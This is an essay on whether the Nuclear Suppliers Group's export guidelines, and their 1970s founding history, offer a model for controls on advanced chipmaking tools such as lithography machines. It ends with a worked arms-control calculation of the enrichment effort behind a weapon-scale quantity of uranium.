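# The Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines as a model for duties on suppliers of chipmaking tools

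## Background: nuclear fuel, chipmaking tools and export controls

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of 48 governments that agree on common rules for exporting nuclear material, equipment and technology. It first met in 1975. Under its guidelines, a member government lets its firms sell certain items only after the buyer's government has made specific promises and accepted international inspection. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance propose similar duties for the few countries whose firms build the machines used to make advanced computer chips.

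### Uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. These are isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in mass, and only uranium-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction by itself. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, so fuel makers enrich the uranium, which means raising that share. According to Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, today's reactors usually use uranium enriched to around 5 per cent, while weapon designers prefer levels above 90 per cent.

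The same machines can enrich uranium to reactor grade or weapons grade. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more, which drives the heavier molecules outward and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine adds only a tiny gain, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in a chain. By Holdren's figures, a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium, but 71 per cent of the work is done by the time the mixture reaches reactor grade, when about 20 kilograms remain. A plant with about 2,900 modern centrifuges can either fuel one large power reactor or enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 bombs of the simplest design.

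Plutonium provides another route to a bomb. Inside a working reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium over hours and days. Some of this plutonium fissions in the reactor and adds to its output, and the rest stays in the spent fuel. A reprocessing plant can separate that plutonium from the waste for use in new reactor fuel or a weapon. Holdren considers reprocessing harder, more dangerous and more difficult to hide than enrichment. A country with a civilian enrichment or reprocessing plant is already much of the way to a bomb, which is why export rules focus so heavily on these plants.

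### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

Nearly every country belongs to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which took effect in 1970. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

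The five nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state obtain them. The other parties give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI also commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A country that sells nuclear equipment therefore has a duty to share it and a duty to be careful with it, and these duties conflict in most disputes about nuclear exports.

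Much of the later supplier system grew out of Article III.2, which limits what parties to the treaty may supply to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes. They may provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce material such as enriched uranium and plutonium, only if the material comes under safeguards. The rule binds every party that sells, nuclear-armed or not, and covers sales to countries that never signed the treaty. Because the condition applies to the material rather than the equipment, a firm may export a centrifuge plant if inspectors will be able to account for the uranium that goes through it.

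The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which its *Safeguards explained* defines as technical measures for checking independently that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful use. The checks are based on accounting. A government declares what material it has and where. Inspectors compare the plant's operating records with the government's reports, measure the stock, take environmental samples, and leave cameras and tamper-proof seals for monitoring between visits. Routine inspections cover only the points in a facility through which the agency expects material to flow.

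That method works badly against a plant that a government has never declared. The IAEA relies on the Additional Protocol to detect such plants. This is a separate legal document that a state may accept in addition to its basic agreement. It gives inspectors wider access, usually at 24 hours' notice, and requires the state to report on its manufacture and export of sensitive nuclear technology. The IAEA's whole operation is large, but not enormous for a system that covers the world. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states during 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

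Safeguards have two limits that matter for any attempt to copy them. First, inspectors can detect and report a diversion but cannot stop it. The IAEA describes the system as an early warning that triggers responses by others. Second, the five nuclear-weapon states are largely outside the system. The IAEA inspects only selected facilities there, under agreements that those states offered voluntarily.

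### How a chip is made, and who makes the tools

Factories called fabs make chips on wafers, which are thin disks of silicon. One machine deposits a very thin layer of material on the wafer, and another coats it with a light-sensitive film called resist. A lithography machine then prints the circuit pattern. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes this machine as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer, and the machine shifts the wafer slightly to print the next copy. Etching tools cut away material along the printed pattern. Ion implanters fire charged particles into the silicon to adjust how well parts of it conduct. Inspection tools check for errors throughout. The fab repeats this layer by layer. According to ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, the full process takes thousands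 of steps and often more than three months.

Lithography largely determines how fine a chip's pattern can be, and two generations of lithography machine recur in the debate over export controls. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The later extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and print the finest patterns.

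Chipmaking tools account for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10 billion to $20 billion cost of building a fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. An ordinary tool may cost $5 million to $10 million, and an EUV machine nearly $400 million.

Five companies sell most of this equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP, in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, its 2025 report to the US Congress on tool sales to China, estimated their combined share of the world market at 80 to 85 per cent. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.)

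| Company | Headquarters | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Most kinds of tool except lithography |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and process control |
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating, etching, deposition, cleaning |

ASML holds about 83 per cent of the lithography market. Its Japanese rivals, Canon and Nikon, sell mainly machines for older kinds of chip, and only ASML makes EUV machines. ASML depends on one German firm, Carl Zeiss SMT, for its lenses and mirrors, and has told investors that it would effectively have to cease business without Zeiss. Germany therefore also has leverage over the trade, although none of the five big toolmakers is headquartered there.

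Fabs rely on the toolmakers to maintain and service the machines after the sale, and the House Select Committee argues that a fab that lost this contact could not keep its production lines competitive. A government that controls servicing therefore keeps some influence over machines that its firms delivered years ago. The largest buyer is China, which spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, or 39 per cent of their combined revenue. China has also spent heavily on its own toolmakers, which by 2023 had 14 per cent of the Chinese market and about 3 per cent of the world market.

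### Why chips limit AI

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Training a leading model takes an enormous number of calculations over a very large body of data, often on thousands of specialised chips connected in one data centre. General performance improves fairly predictably as developers add compute. Running a single copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips, but serving millions of users takes a great many. A developer that cannot get enough advanced chips therefore has to train smaller models, train more slowly or serve fewer people.

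Compute is also physical, unlike the other inputs. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can recall a copy once it has been released. A chip has to be made in a factory, and a seller can refuse to ship it. Sastry and colleagues add that officials can count chips, that large data centres are hard to hide, and that very few firms carry out some production steps.

Controls on computing power have several weak points. Some specialised systems with dangerous abilities need little compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. If a developer publishes a trained model, or a thief steals it, others can use it without paying to train it. Controlling the tools rather than the chips adds a further complication. A lithography machine is at least two steps removed from any AI system, since a fab uses it to make chips and a data centre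 then uses the chips to train models. Many of the tools that make AI chips also make chips for cars, phones and factory equipment.

### What an export licence is

An export licence is a government's permission for a firm to send a particular item to a foreign buyer. Governments require licences for arms and for dual-use items, which have both commercial and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licences for dual-use items, including chipmaking tools.

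A sale may require a licence because of the item, the customer or the purpose. An EUV machine needs a licence for any customer in China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and people whose activities it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy, and selling to those on it, such as the Chinese company Huawei, can require a licence. An otherwise unrestricted machine needs a licence if the buyer is likely to make advanced AI chips with it.

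A government can require a licence for an export without banning it. BIS put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List in 2020 but continued to grant licences for sales of tools to it. In other cases officials start from a presumption of denial and approve very little. A government can also attach conditions to its approval. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that in August 2025 BIS approved two American AI chips for sale in China on the understanding that the US government would receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. Nuclear exporters have used the same power to demand inspections.

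### Treaties, supplier groups and national controls

National officials nearly always decide whether to grant a licence, but the rules they apply can come from quite different sources.

A treaty such as the NPT binds every state that ratifies it, buyers as well as sellers, and each side gets something from the other. It is slow to change, because an amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. A state can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

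An informal supplier group makes agreements among sellers only, and these are not legally binding. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the history of the earliest nuclear example, the Zangger Committee. Between 1971 and 1974 fifteen states met in Vienna, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, because the NPT did not define the equipment covered by Article III.2. They wanted a common definition, which became the "trigger list" of items whose export requires safeguards, and common terms of sale to keep competition between them fair. Each government then told the others in writing that it would apply the result through its own export law. The NSG works in much the same way. The closest equivalent for chipmaking tools is the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, in which more than forty states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use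 goods. It decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so it has little room to adopt new controls.

Most restrictions on chipmaking tools are instead national controls, which one government writes and can change on its own. The United States greatly expanded its controls in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan have since adopted theirs after negotiating with Washington. American controls also apply to foreign firms. Under the foreign direct product rule, a Japanese firm that makes a tool with American technology, software or parts may need an American licence to ship it from Japan to China. Allies do not always accept this. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister told parliament that his government opposed the reach of a US bill that would press allies to tighten their controls on tools, Ma (2026) reported in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese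 state newspaper *Global Times*.

### The likeness

Some writers compare today's toolmaking countries to the nuclear exporters of the 1970s. They see both as small groups of states whose firms sell equipment that is very hard to build from scratch, and that buyers mostly want for ordinary purposes but could also use for dangerous ones. Sastry and colleagues draw a related parallel between enriching uranium and training an AI model, which they call suggestive but imperfect. If the comparison holds even roughly, it raises the question of what suppliers of chipmaking tools owe the rest of the world for what their machines make possible, a question that Article III.2 answered for nuclear equipment.

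## Agreement among suppliers: how the Nuclear Suppliers Group was founded, 1974 to 1978

### India's test and the rules of the time

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had supplied heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural, unenriched uranium.

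CIRUS was under no safeguards. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a history of the NSG based largely on British archives, explains that this was partly because Canada and India agreed the transfer before the IAEA existed. The NPT, which India never joined, also came too late to cover the transfer. In June 1974 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that the American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy". The record of that talk is in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection with commentary by the historian William Burr.

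Suppliers had already tried to coordinate in the 1960s. When India was looking for a power reactor, the United States brought Western exporters together to discuss safeguards. They came to see the problem similarly, but France insisted on judging each sale separately, and no common system followed.

### The Zangger Committee's list

A second attempt was nearly complete by the time of the test. The Zangger Committee had settled its trigger list in 1972 but waited two years to publish it. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, attributes the delay to the Soviet Union, which was slow to take part.

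The list appeared in September 1974, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). It covered nuclear material, reactors and some of their main parts, heavy water, very pure graphite, plants for making or reprocessing fuel, and equipment for enriching uranium. It exempted small quantities, such as shipments totalling up to 30 tonnes of graphite a year from a supplier to one country. The committee named only two pieces of specialised equipment for reprocessing plants, a machine for chopping up spent fuel and a tank shaped to prevent a chain reaction in the dissolved fuel. Britain had worked to keep the list short, according to *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), an archive's description of a British government file.

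The list covered equipment but not know-how, so a firm could sell designs for an enrichment plant without any requirement for safeguards. It also applied only to buyers outside the NPT, because the treaty already required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

France's absence was a bigger gap than either of these. France refused to sign the treaty that the committee existed to interpret, so it stayed out and could sell on any terms it liked. Officials in Washington saw the danger before India's test. The National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), an interagency report dated 25 March, proposed talks with other suppliers about enrichment and reprocessing. The motive was partly commercial, since equal terms would stop American firms losing orders to less demanding competitors. In a passage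 that the National Security Archive quotes, the report warned that committee members might disregard the list if they expected France to undercut them by selling the same items without safeguards. Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, later told the British that it might have been wiser not to tie the list to the NPT.

### Kissinger's small meeting

Kissinger had dismissed the NPT, but the Indian test changed his approach. On 3 June 1974 he signed a directive endorsing talks among suppliers. At a staff meeting on 2 August he decided to go ahead with the talks, though he did not want the United States to carry the burden alone. He argued that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States.

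Later that month his advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference with many governments and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states. He chose the smaller meeting, and Burr thinks this was probably because a few suppliers would be easier to manage and more likely to agree.

The Americans approached Moscow in October. The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but it had co-sponsored the NPT and had been careful about what it sold. Kissinger's staff worried that the Soviets would dislike being the only Communist government among American allies, and considered assuring them that the first group would be the nucleus of a larger one with room for Soviet allies. By 21 December the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend, and Japan had not replied. West Germany would come if all the key suppliers did, which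 meant that the plan now depended on France.

### What it took to bring France in

France had commercial reasons to hold back. The oil price shock of 1973 had made many countries want reactors, and the French and West German industries were taking business from the Americans. By Sarkar's figures, France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in 1965–69 to 18 per cent in 1975–79, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 per cent. Both countries were also about to sell reprocessing plants, the most sensitive kind. France had deals in hand with South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany was negotiating one with Brazil.

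French leaders disagreed about proliferation. The Gaullists, followers of the former president Charles de Gaulle, thought that more nuclear-armed states would weaken the two superpowers and give a middle power like France more room to act. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who won the presidency the day after India's test, took proliferation more seriously, but his Gaullist prime minister, Jacques Chirac, favoured exports. French diplomats told the Americans that they feared being seen to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves, but equally feared that a conference would isolate France or make it look like a renegade.

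Giscard raised his doubts with President Gerald Ford in Martinique in December 1974. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he mainly feared a repeat of CoCom, the committee through which the Western allies vetted one another's exports to Communist countries. He complained that one sale of electronics to Poland had taken three years to get through. Kissinger replied that his plan was quite different, because the suppliers would agree on safeguards once and each could then sell as many reactors as it liked without asking any central authority. Under this plan, France would not have to join the NPT.

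The French wanted written assurances, which Kissinger gave in a letter to their foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, on 18 April 1975. The State Department's *Exploratory Meeting of Nuclear Suppliers* (1975) reproduces the letter. The suppliers would decide only by common agreement and would not pressure any one of them. Their meetings would be confidential and informal, no institution would enforce their decisions, and those decisions would generally not apply to earlier deals. The other suppliers would not discriminate against France for staying outside the NPT. French officials had already predicted that this arrangement would produce the "least common denominator", and George Vest, a senior State Department official who worked on the talks, had conceded that this was the nature of such activities.

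The governments of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London on 23 April 1975. Sonnenfeldt, Lodal and Elliott (1975), in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*, advised Kissinger to seek no commitments at this first meeting, "so as not to scare anyone away". Yet they also warned that a country could divert enough plutonium for several bombs a year from a reprocessing plant under international safeguards.

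The seven suppliers settled most of the terms that day. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* reports that they broadly agreed that buyers should promise not to make nuclear explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on what they bought, guard it properly and pass it on only under the same conditions. They differed over enrichment and reprocessing plants. France refused to require buyers of those plants to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and West Germany generally sided with France. The other governments, whatever their own views, refused to accept stricter conditions than France did. After three more meetings, the suppliers had a text by the end of November 1975.

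### The five American aims and the guidelines

The United States sent a note listing five aims with its 1974 invitations, and Stewart reproduces those aims. The IAEA published the finished rules in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), and their main elements were already in the 1975 version.

| American aim, 1974 | Guidelines, 1975 and 1978 |
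|---|---|
| Cooperate with non-nuclear-weapon states only under agreements on peaceful use | The buyer's government must formally rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device |
| Supply only under IAEA safeguards | Safeguards on listed items, and on some plants copied from them, but not on the buyer's other nuclear activities |
| Special restraint on weapons-grade material and on enrichment and reprocessing | Suppliers "should exercise restraint" and encourage multinational plants; enrichment above 20 per cent needs the supplier's consent |
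| Physical protection of materials and plants | Agreed levels of protection for each category of material |
| Possible stringent conditions for unstable countries and regions | Suppliers consult one another on sensitive cases, as each thinks appropriate |

Two of the five aims survived almost intact. The ban on explosive use addressed the Indian case, because a buyer could no longer call an explosion peaceful and claim to have kept its word. The rules on physical protection were detailed and caused little argument.

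The guidelines improved on the Zangger list. They covered technical data for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production, as well as equipment. They also dealt with copying. If a country bought a centrifuge plant and then started up another within an agreed period of at least 20 years, the suppliers would presume that the second plant used technology from the first, and it would need safeguards too. The rules applied to every non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it had joined the NPT. France had sought confirmation of this because it regarded any distinction based on the treaty as discriminatory.

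The provisions on enrichment and reprocessing plants were much weaker. Washington had wanted suppliers to take part in running any such plant they sold, but after strong opposition, suppliers were only expected to encourage this. Each government could decide for itself what "restraint" meant. In March 1976 Sauvagnargues told Kissinger that the planned reprocessing plant for Pakistan was in keeping with the principles agreed in London, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). Kissinger could not point to a rule against it. France later gave up the sale, but only after direct bargaining with Washington.

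The guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards, which Canada had championed and France had rejected as NPT obligations under another name. Nor did they control dual-use items, then called "grey areas". The suppliers also created no standing body and no routine for sharing intelligence about what suspect buyers were trying to obtain. Vest wrote in a note to Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology by itself.

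### Publication and the dormant years

The group grew in 1976, when Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined. The members also considered inviting Australia, but decided that this would oblige them to invite other uranium producers, including South Africa, Niger and Gabon.

News of the secret talks had leaked to the press, and Iran, Brazil, Yugoslavia and other buyers complained that the suppliers were violating Article IV of the NPT, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. At a meeting in September 1977 the members agreed to publish the guidelines, partly to end talk of a secret cartel. On 11 January 1978 fifteen governments, now including Switzerland, wrote separately to the IAEA, each announcing its own decision to follow the guidelines. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland added that they did not yet have the laws to apply the rules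 on technology in full. The Soviet Union and three of its allies added that they wanted full-scope safeguards, as did President Jimmy Carter's administration. On this issue, the main dispute among the suppliers, the Soviet Union was closer to the United States than France was.

The suppliers held a full meeting in September 1977 and a working group meeting in mid-1978, then did not meet again until March 1991. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had wanted to continue, but the French argued that the group had done its job and that another meeting would convince developing countries that the suppliers were ganging up on them. Carter cared most about reprocessing, and in October 1977 his administration launched an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which included buyers as well as sellers and took the next two years. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of Carter's non-proliferation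 policy, told Stewart decades later that the study had kicked the question of full-scope safeguards "into the long grass".

Governments still used the published guidelines during the gap, but they had no shared forum for new problems. When British officials found Pakistan buying uncontrolled industrial parts for centrifuges, they had to approach other governments one at a time. The Zangger Committee was still meeting, and in 1981 Britain took it a proposal on centrifuge components, arguing that the committee had more members than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, drew its authority from the NPT and was less open to the charge of discrimination. The committee added detail on centrifuges in 1984, on reprocessing in 1985 and on gaseous diffusion, another enrichment method, in 1990, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Its tie to the treaty gave it a legitimacy that the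 suppliers' group lacked, although the same tie had kept France out of the committee in the early 1970s.

The suppliers met again at The Hague in March 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. By then France was ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and in 1992 it joined the NPT.

### When the group began to work

Burr, in his commentary for the National Security Archive, dates the group's real founding to the mid-1970s. He accepts that Kissinger's promises to France limited the group to rules every member would accept, but he sees no alternative, because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France. In his view, the group became an important and lasting part of the non-proliferation system.

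Stewart argues that the group of the 1970s was incomplete and became a working regime only after 1991. Within about a year of reconvening, the members had adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, a separate set of controls on dual-use items, annual meetings and a system for telling one another about refused licences. They had discussed most of this in the 1970s without agreeing on it. Stewart thinks the long pause did harm, because if the suppliers had kept meeting, even without settling full-scope safeguards, they would probably have coordinated controls on dual-use goods years earlier.

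The two historians agree on most of the facts, but Stewart's account fits the comparison of aims and results better. By 1978 the suppliers had a common list and common minimum terms, but no way to respond to a buyer who found a way round them. His claim about the lost years is less certain, because France preferred informal contacts to action through the group and could have blocked new controls at any meeting under the consensus rule. The effect of the London talks on French behaviour is also hard to judge. Elliott and Marcum (1976) told the White House that France had reportedly decided to stop exporting reprocessing technology, which would have been a large change. Sarkar, however, traces the French shift mainly to Giscard's struggle with the Gaullists and to bilateral deals with Washington.

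### Starting a supplier group

American officials had proposed talks on a supplier group two months before India's test, but the test won the idea a powerful sponsor. In 1991, the discovery of Iraq's programme did much the same for a long-standing proposal for dual-use controls. Both times, governments could trace the danger to things that their own firms had sold. That would be harder with chipmaking tools, because after an AI disaster few people would look first at who had sold the machines that made the chips.

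The toolmaking countries are better placed to agree than the nuclear suppliers were, at least in number. Kissinger needed agreement among seven governments, including the Soviet Union, his country's main adversary. The five largest toolmakers are based in three countries, all of them allies.

Even a small group can agree only to what its most reluctant member will accept. In 1975 that member was France, which obtained weak rules, a veto, an exemption for most existing contracts and freedom from any enforcing body. Kissinger accepted a weak agreement because he thought a stricter one without France would be worthless. Most of the suppliers had wanted full-scope safeguards from the start, but the group adopted them only in 1992, after France had changed its mind. An agreement on chipmaking tools with the same terms would not cover machines that fabs already own, and would require no more of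 any government than its exporters could tolerate. The United States, by contrast, has so far acted first on chipmaking tools and negotiated with its allies afterwards.

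## What makes an item controllable: enrichment equipment and lithography machines compared

Agreement among suppliers achieves little if buyers can make the item themselves or find it elsewhere. The NSG tests for this by limiting its dual-use list to items that are "significant" and "controllable", according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group's own account of its rules. The account defines neither word. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) partly clarify "significant", since they apply to goods that could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive, to nuclear work outside safeguards or to nuclear terrorism.

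An item's significance depends on how directly dangerous its output is and how much of that output one machine can produce. Whether suppliers can control the item depends on how many firms make it, how long a buyer would need to copy it, whether the owner still needs the maker's parts and engineers after the sale, and how easily the owner could hide it. If most buyers want the item for harmless purposes, exporters lose a lot of trade under strict controls, and governments find those controls hard to maintain.

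The NSG puts uranium centrifuges on its trigger list rather than its dual-use list because firms build them only to enrich uranium, but the same properties explain how well a control on them works. The table compares them with the two kinds of lithography machine. Many of the lithography figures come from *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an argument for tighter controls that Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Others come from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

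| Property | Gas centrifuges | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | At least ten countries have built them | ASML only | ASML (about 90 per cent of shipments), Nikon and, since 2026, a Chinese firm |
| Copying | Pakistan took less than ten years | China has a prototype that has made no chips | China has begun small-scale production |
| Need for the maker after the sale | Low | High | High, with maintenance about every six months |
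| Ease of hiding | A plant fits inside a mountain | 180 tonnes, the size of a school bus | Large, and useful only inside a fab |
| Ordinary use | Reactor fuel | Advanced chips for phones, computers and data centres | A broad range of chips |
| Distance from harm | Output can be bomb material | At least two steps from an AI system | At least two steps from an AI system |

### Makers and copies

EUV machines have a narrower supply than any nuclear item. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's list, whereas some steps in chip production depend on a single company. Controlling an item with 59 manufacturers requires a group of governments that trust one another to refuse the same buyers. Because ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines, the Dutch government can stop the trade alone, and it has barred ASML from sending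 them to China since 2019.

Supply of immersion DUV machines is nearly as concentrated. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share of shipments at 90 per cent, while ChinaTechNews, in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), quotes a figure of 98.7 per cent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On either estimate, until the summer of 2026 the Dutch and Japanese governments could together have cut off almost all of the world's supply.

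Centrifuges have spread much further. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all built them without a leading industrial base. Pakistan began in the mid-1970s, when the engineer A. Q. Khan brought home designs from his job at a Dutch contractor. It was producing highly enriched uranium by the early 1980s. Once a country has a workable design, it can make many of the parts on ordinary industrial equipment. The NSG learned this from Iraq. In its own account, which does not name the country, the NSG says that a party to the NPT had bought uncontrolled dual-use items and used them to build items on the trigger list.

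The two technologies also differ in how useful a poor copy is. A country whose centrifuges perform poorly can compensate by building more of them. A lithography machine has to place each layer of a pattern precisely on top of the last one, thousands of times a day. If it drifts, the chips on the wafer fail, and adding another bad machine only ruins more wafers. Chinese fabs can accept a high failure rate because the state supports them, but beyond a certain level of error they would get no working chips.

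An EUV machine is also unusually hard to build. It contains more than 100,000 parts. Lasers hit droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn them into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off the EUV light. Almost every known material absorbs that light, so the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. Carl Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors. A buyer who obtained complete drawings would still need suppliers able to make the parts to specification.

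### Servicing

The American Enterprise Institute reports that immersion DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML's own staff often do this work inside Chinese fabs. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to end this service for any machine that can make near-frontier chips. Otherwise, they argue, China could keep its existing machines running indefinitely, even if new sales stopped.

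Engineers from chipmaking tool suppliers already visit customers regularly, which gives the supplier some knowledge of how the customer uses the machine and a means of stopping it. Enrichment suppliers never had an equivalent. A country that can build centrifuges can also build replacements, and good centrifuges run for many years without attention, so nuclear exporters relied on promises and inspectors to influence a plant after delivery.

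The supplier's hold on the customer is probably strongest before the supplier uses it. Once a supplier withdraws its engineers, the customer has a strong reason to train its own and buy parts elsewhere. Reuters reported that Chinese researchers were already salvaging components from older ASML machines and buying others second-hand, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that hid the final buyer. Auctions in China were still selling old ASML lithography equipment in October 2025. A government that controls only complete machines does not restrict this trade. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that controls should eventually cover important components, but they put complete machines first because assembling one from separately bought parts is much slower and harder.

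### Hiding a plant

A centrifuge plant is compact and uses little electricity. Iran built one for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain at Fordow, and work was well advanced before Western governments revealed the site in 2009. But uranium leaves traces, which greatly helps inspectors. A swab from a wall or a piece of equipment can show that someone has enriched uranium nearby, and to what level.

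Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them as they might detect nuclear material, and that many nuclear inspection methods depend on matching radiation to the known properties of uranium and plutonium. This is a serious problem for tracking chips, which are small, valuable and numerous, but it matters less for the machines that make them. ASML sells only a few hundred lithography machines a year and knows where it installed each one, and 180 tonnes of equipment is hard to smuggle.

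A state can evidently hide the development of a lithography machine on its own territory, despite the machine's size. The Chinese EUV prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor in Shenzhen, and its builders finished it in early 2025, months before Reuters revealed it in December. Staff worked under false names with matching identity cards. Hiding large-scale chip production is harder, because the chips go into phones and servers that foreign engineers can buy and take apart.

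### Ordinary customers

Centrifuges serve a single industry, and a country that wants reactor fuel can buy it from abroad without owning any. Refusing to sell an enrichment plant therefore deprives an honest buyer of little. Lithography machines serve almost every industry that uses electronics. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, by the American Enterprise Institute's count, and ASML's total sales to China were nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue. That share had fallen to roughly 16 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). A government that blocked those sales would still be giving up a large business.

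The ordinary trade in lithography machines also makes it easier to conceal a purchase meant for AI chips. An immersion machine that a fab bought to make chips for cars can make AI chips if the fab exposes the most detailed layers several times. SMIC, which had no EUV machines, sold chips made this way in 2022. Most buyers will tell a licensing officer the truth about what they intend to do, but the officer has no easy way to identify those who don't. EUV machines are a simpler case because they are worth their price only for advanced chips, although most of those chips do not go into AI systems that anyone would consider dangerous.

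### How much enrichment a bomb takes

The nuclear industry measures the effort of enrichment in separative work units. To find the number of units for a given job, compare the uranium that goes in (the feed) with the two streams that come out, which are the enriched product and the depleted leftovers (the tails):

Work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are their shares of uranium-235. V is a standard function that gives a value to uranium at each level of enrichment:

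V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Suppose a plant produces 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which is close to the amount that the IAEA uses as its yardstick for a first weapon. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and this example assumes that the plant leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. Because no uranium-235 is lost, the plant needs 25 × (0.9 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 5,456 kilograms of feed, and leaves about 5,431 kilograms of tails. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass gives roughly 44, 31,345 and 26,566. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives about 4,800 units.

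How many machines this takes depends on their quality. Holdren's plant of about 2,900 modern centrifuges can fuel one large power reactor, and such a reactor needs somewhat more than 100,000 units a year, so each machine must provide about 40. At that rate, 4,800 units equal 120 machine-years: 120 centrifuges running for one year, or 240 for six months. Iran's first-generation centrifuges managed roughly one unit a year, so the same job would take 4,800 machine-years. (Holdren's estimate of 15 bombs a year from his plant works out at about 190 machines per bomb, because it allows more uranium for the simplest design.)

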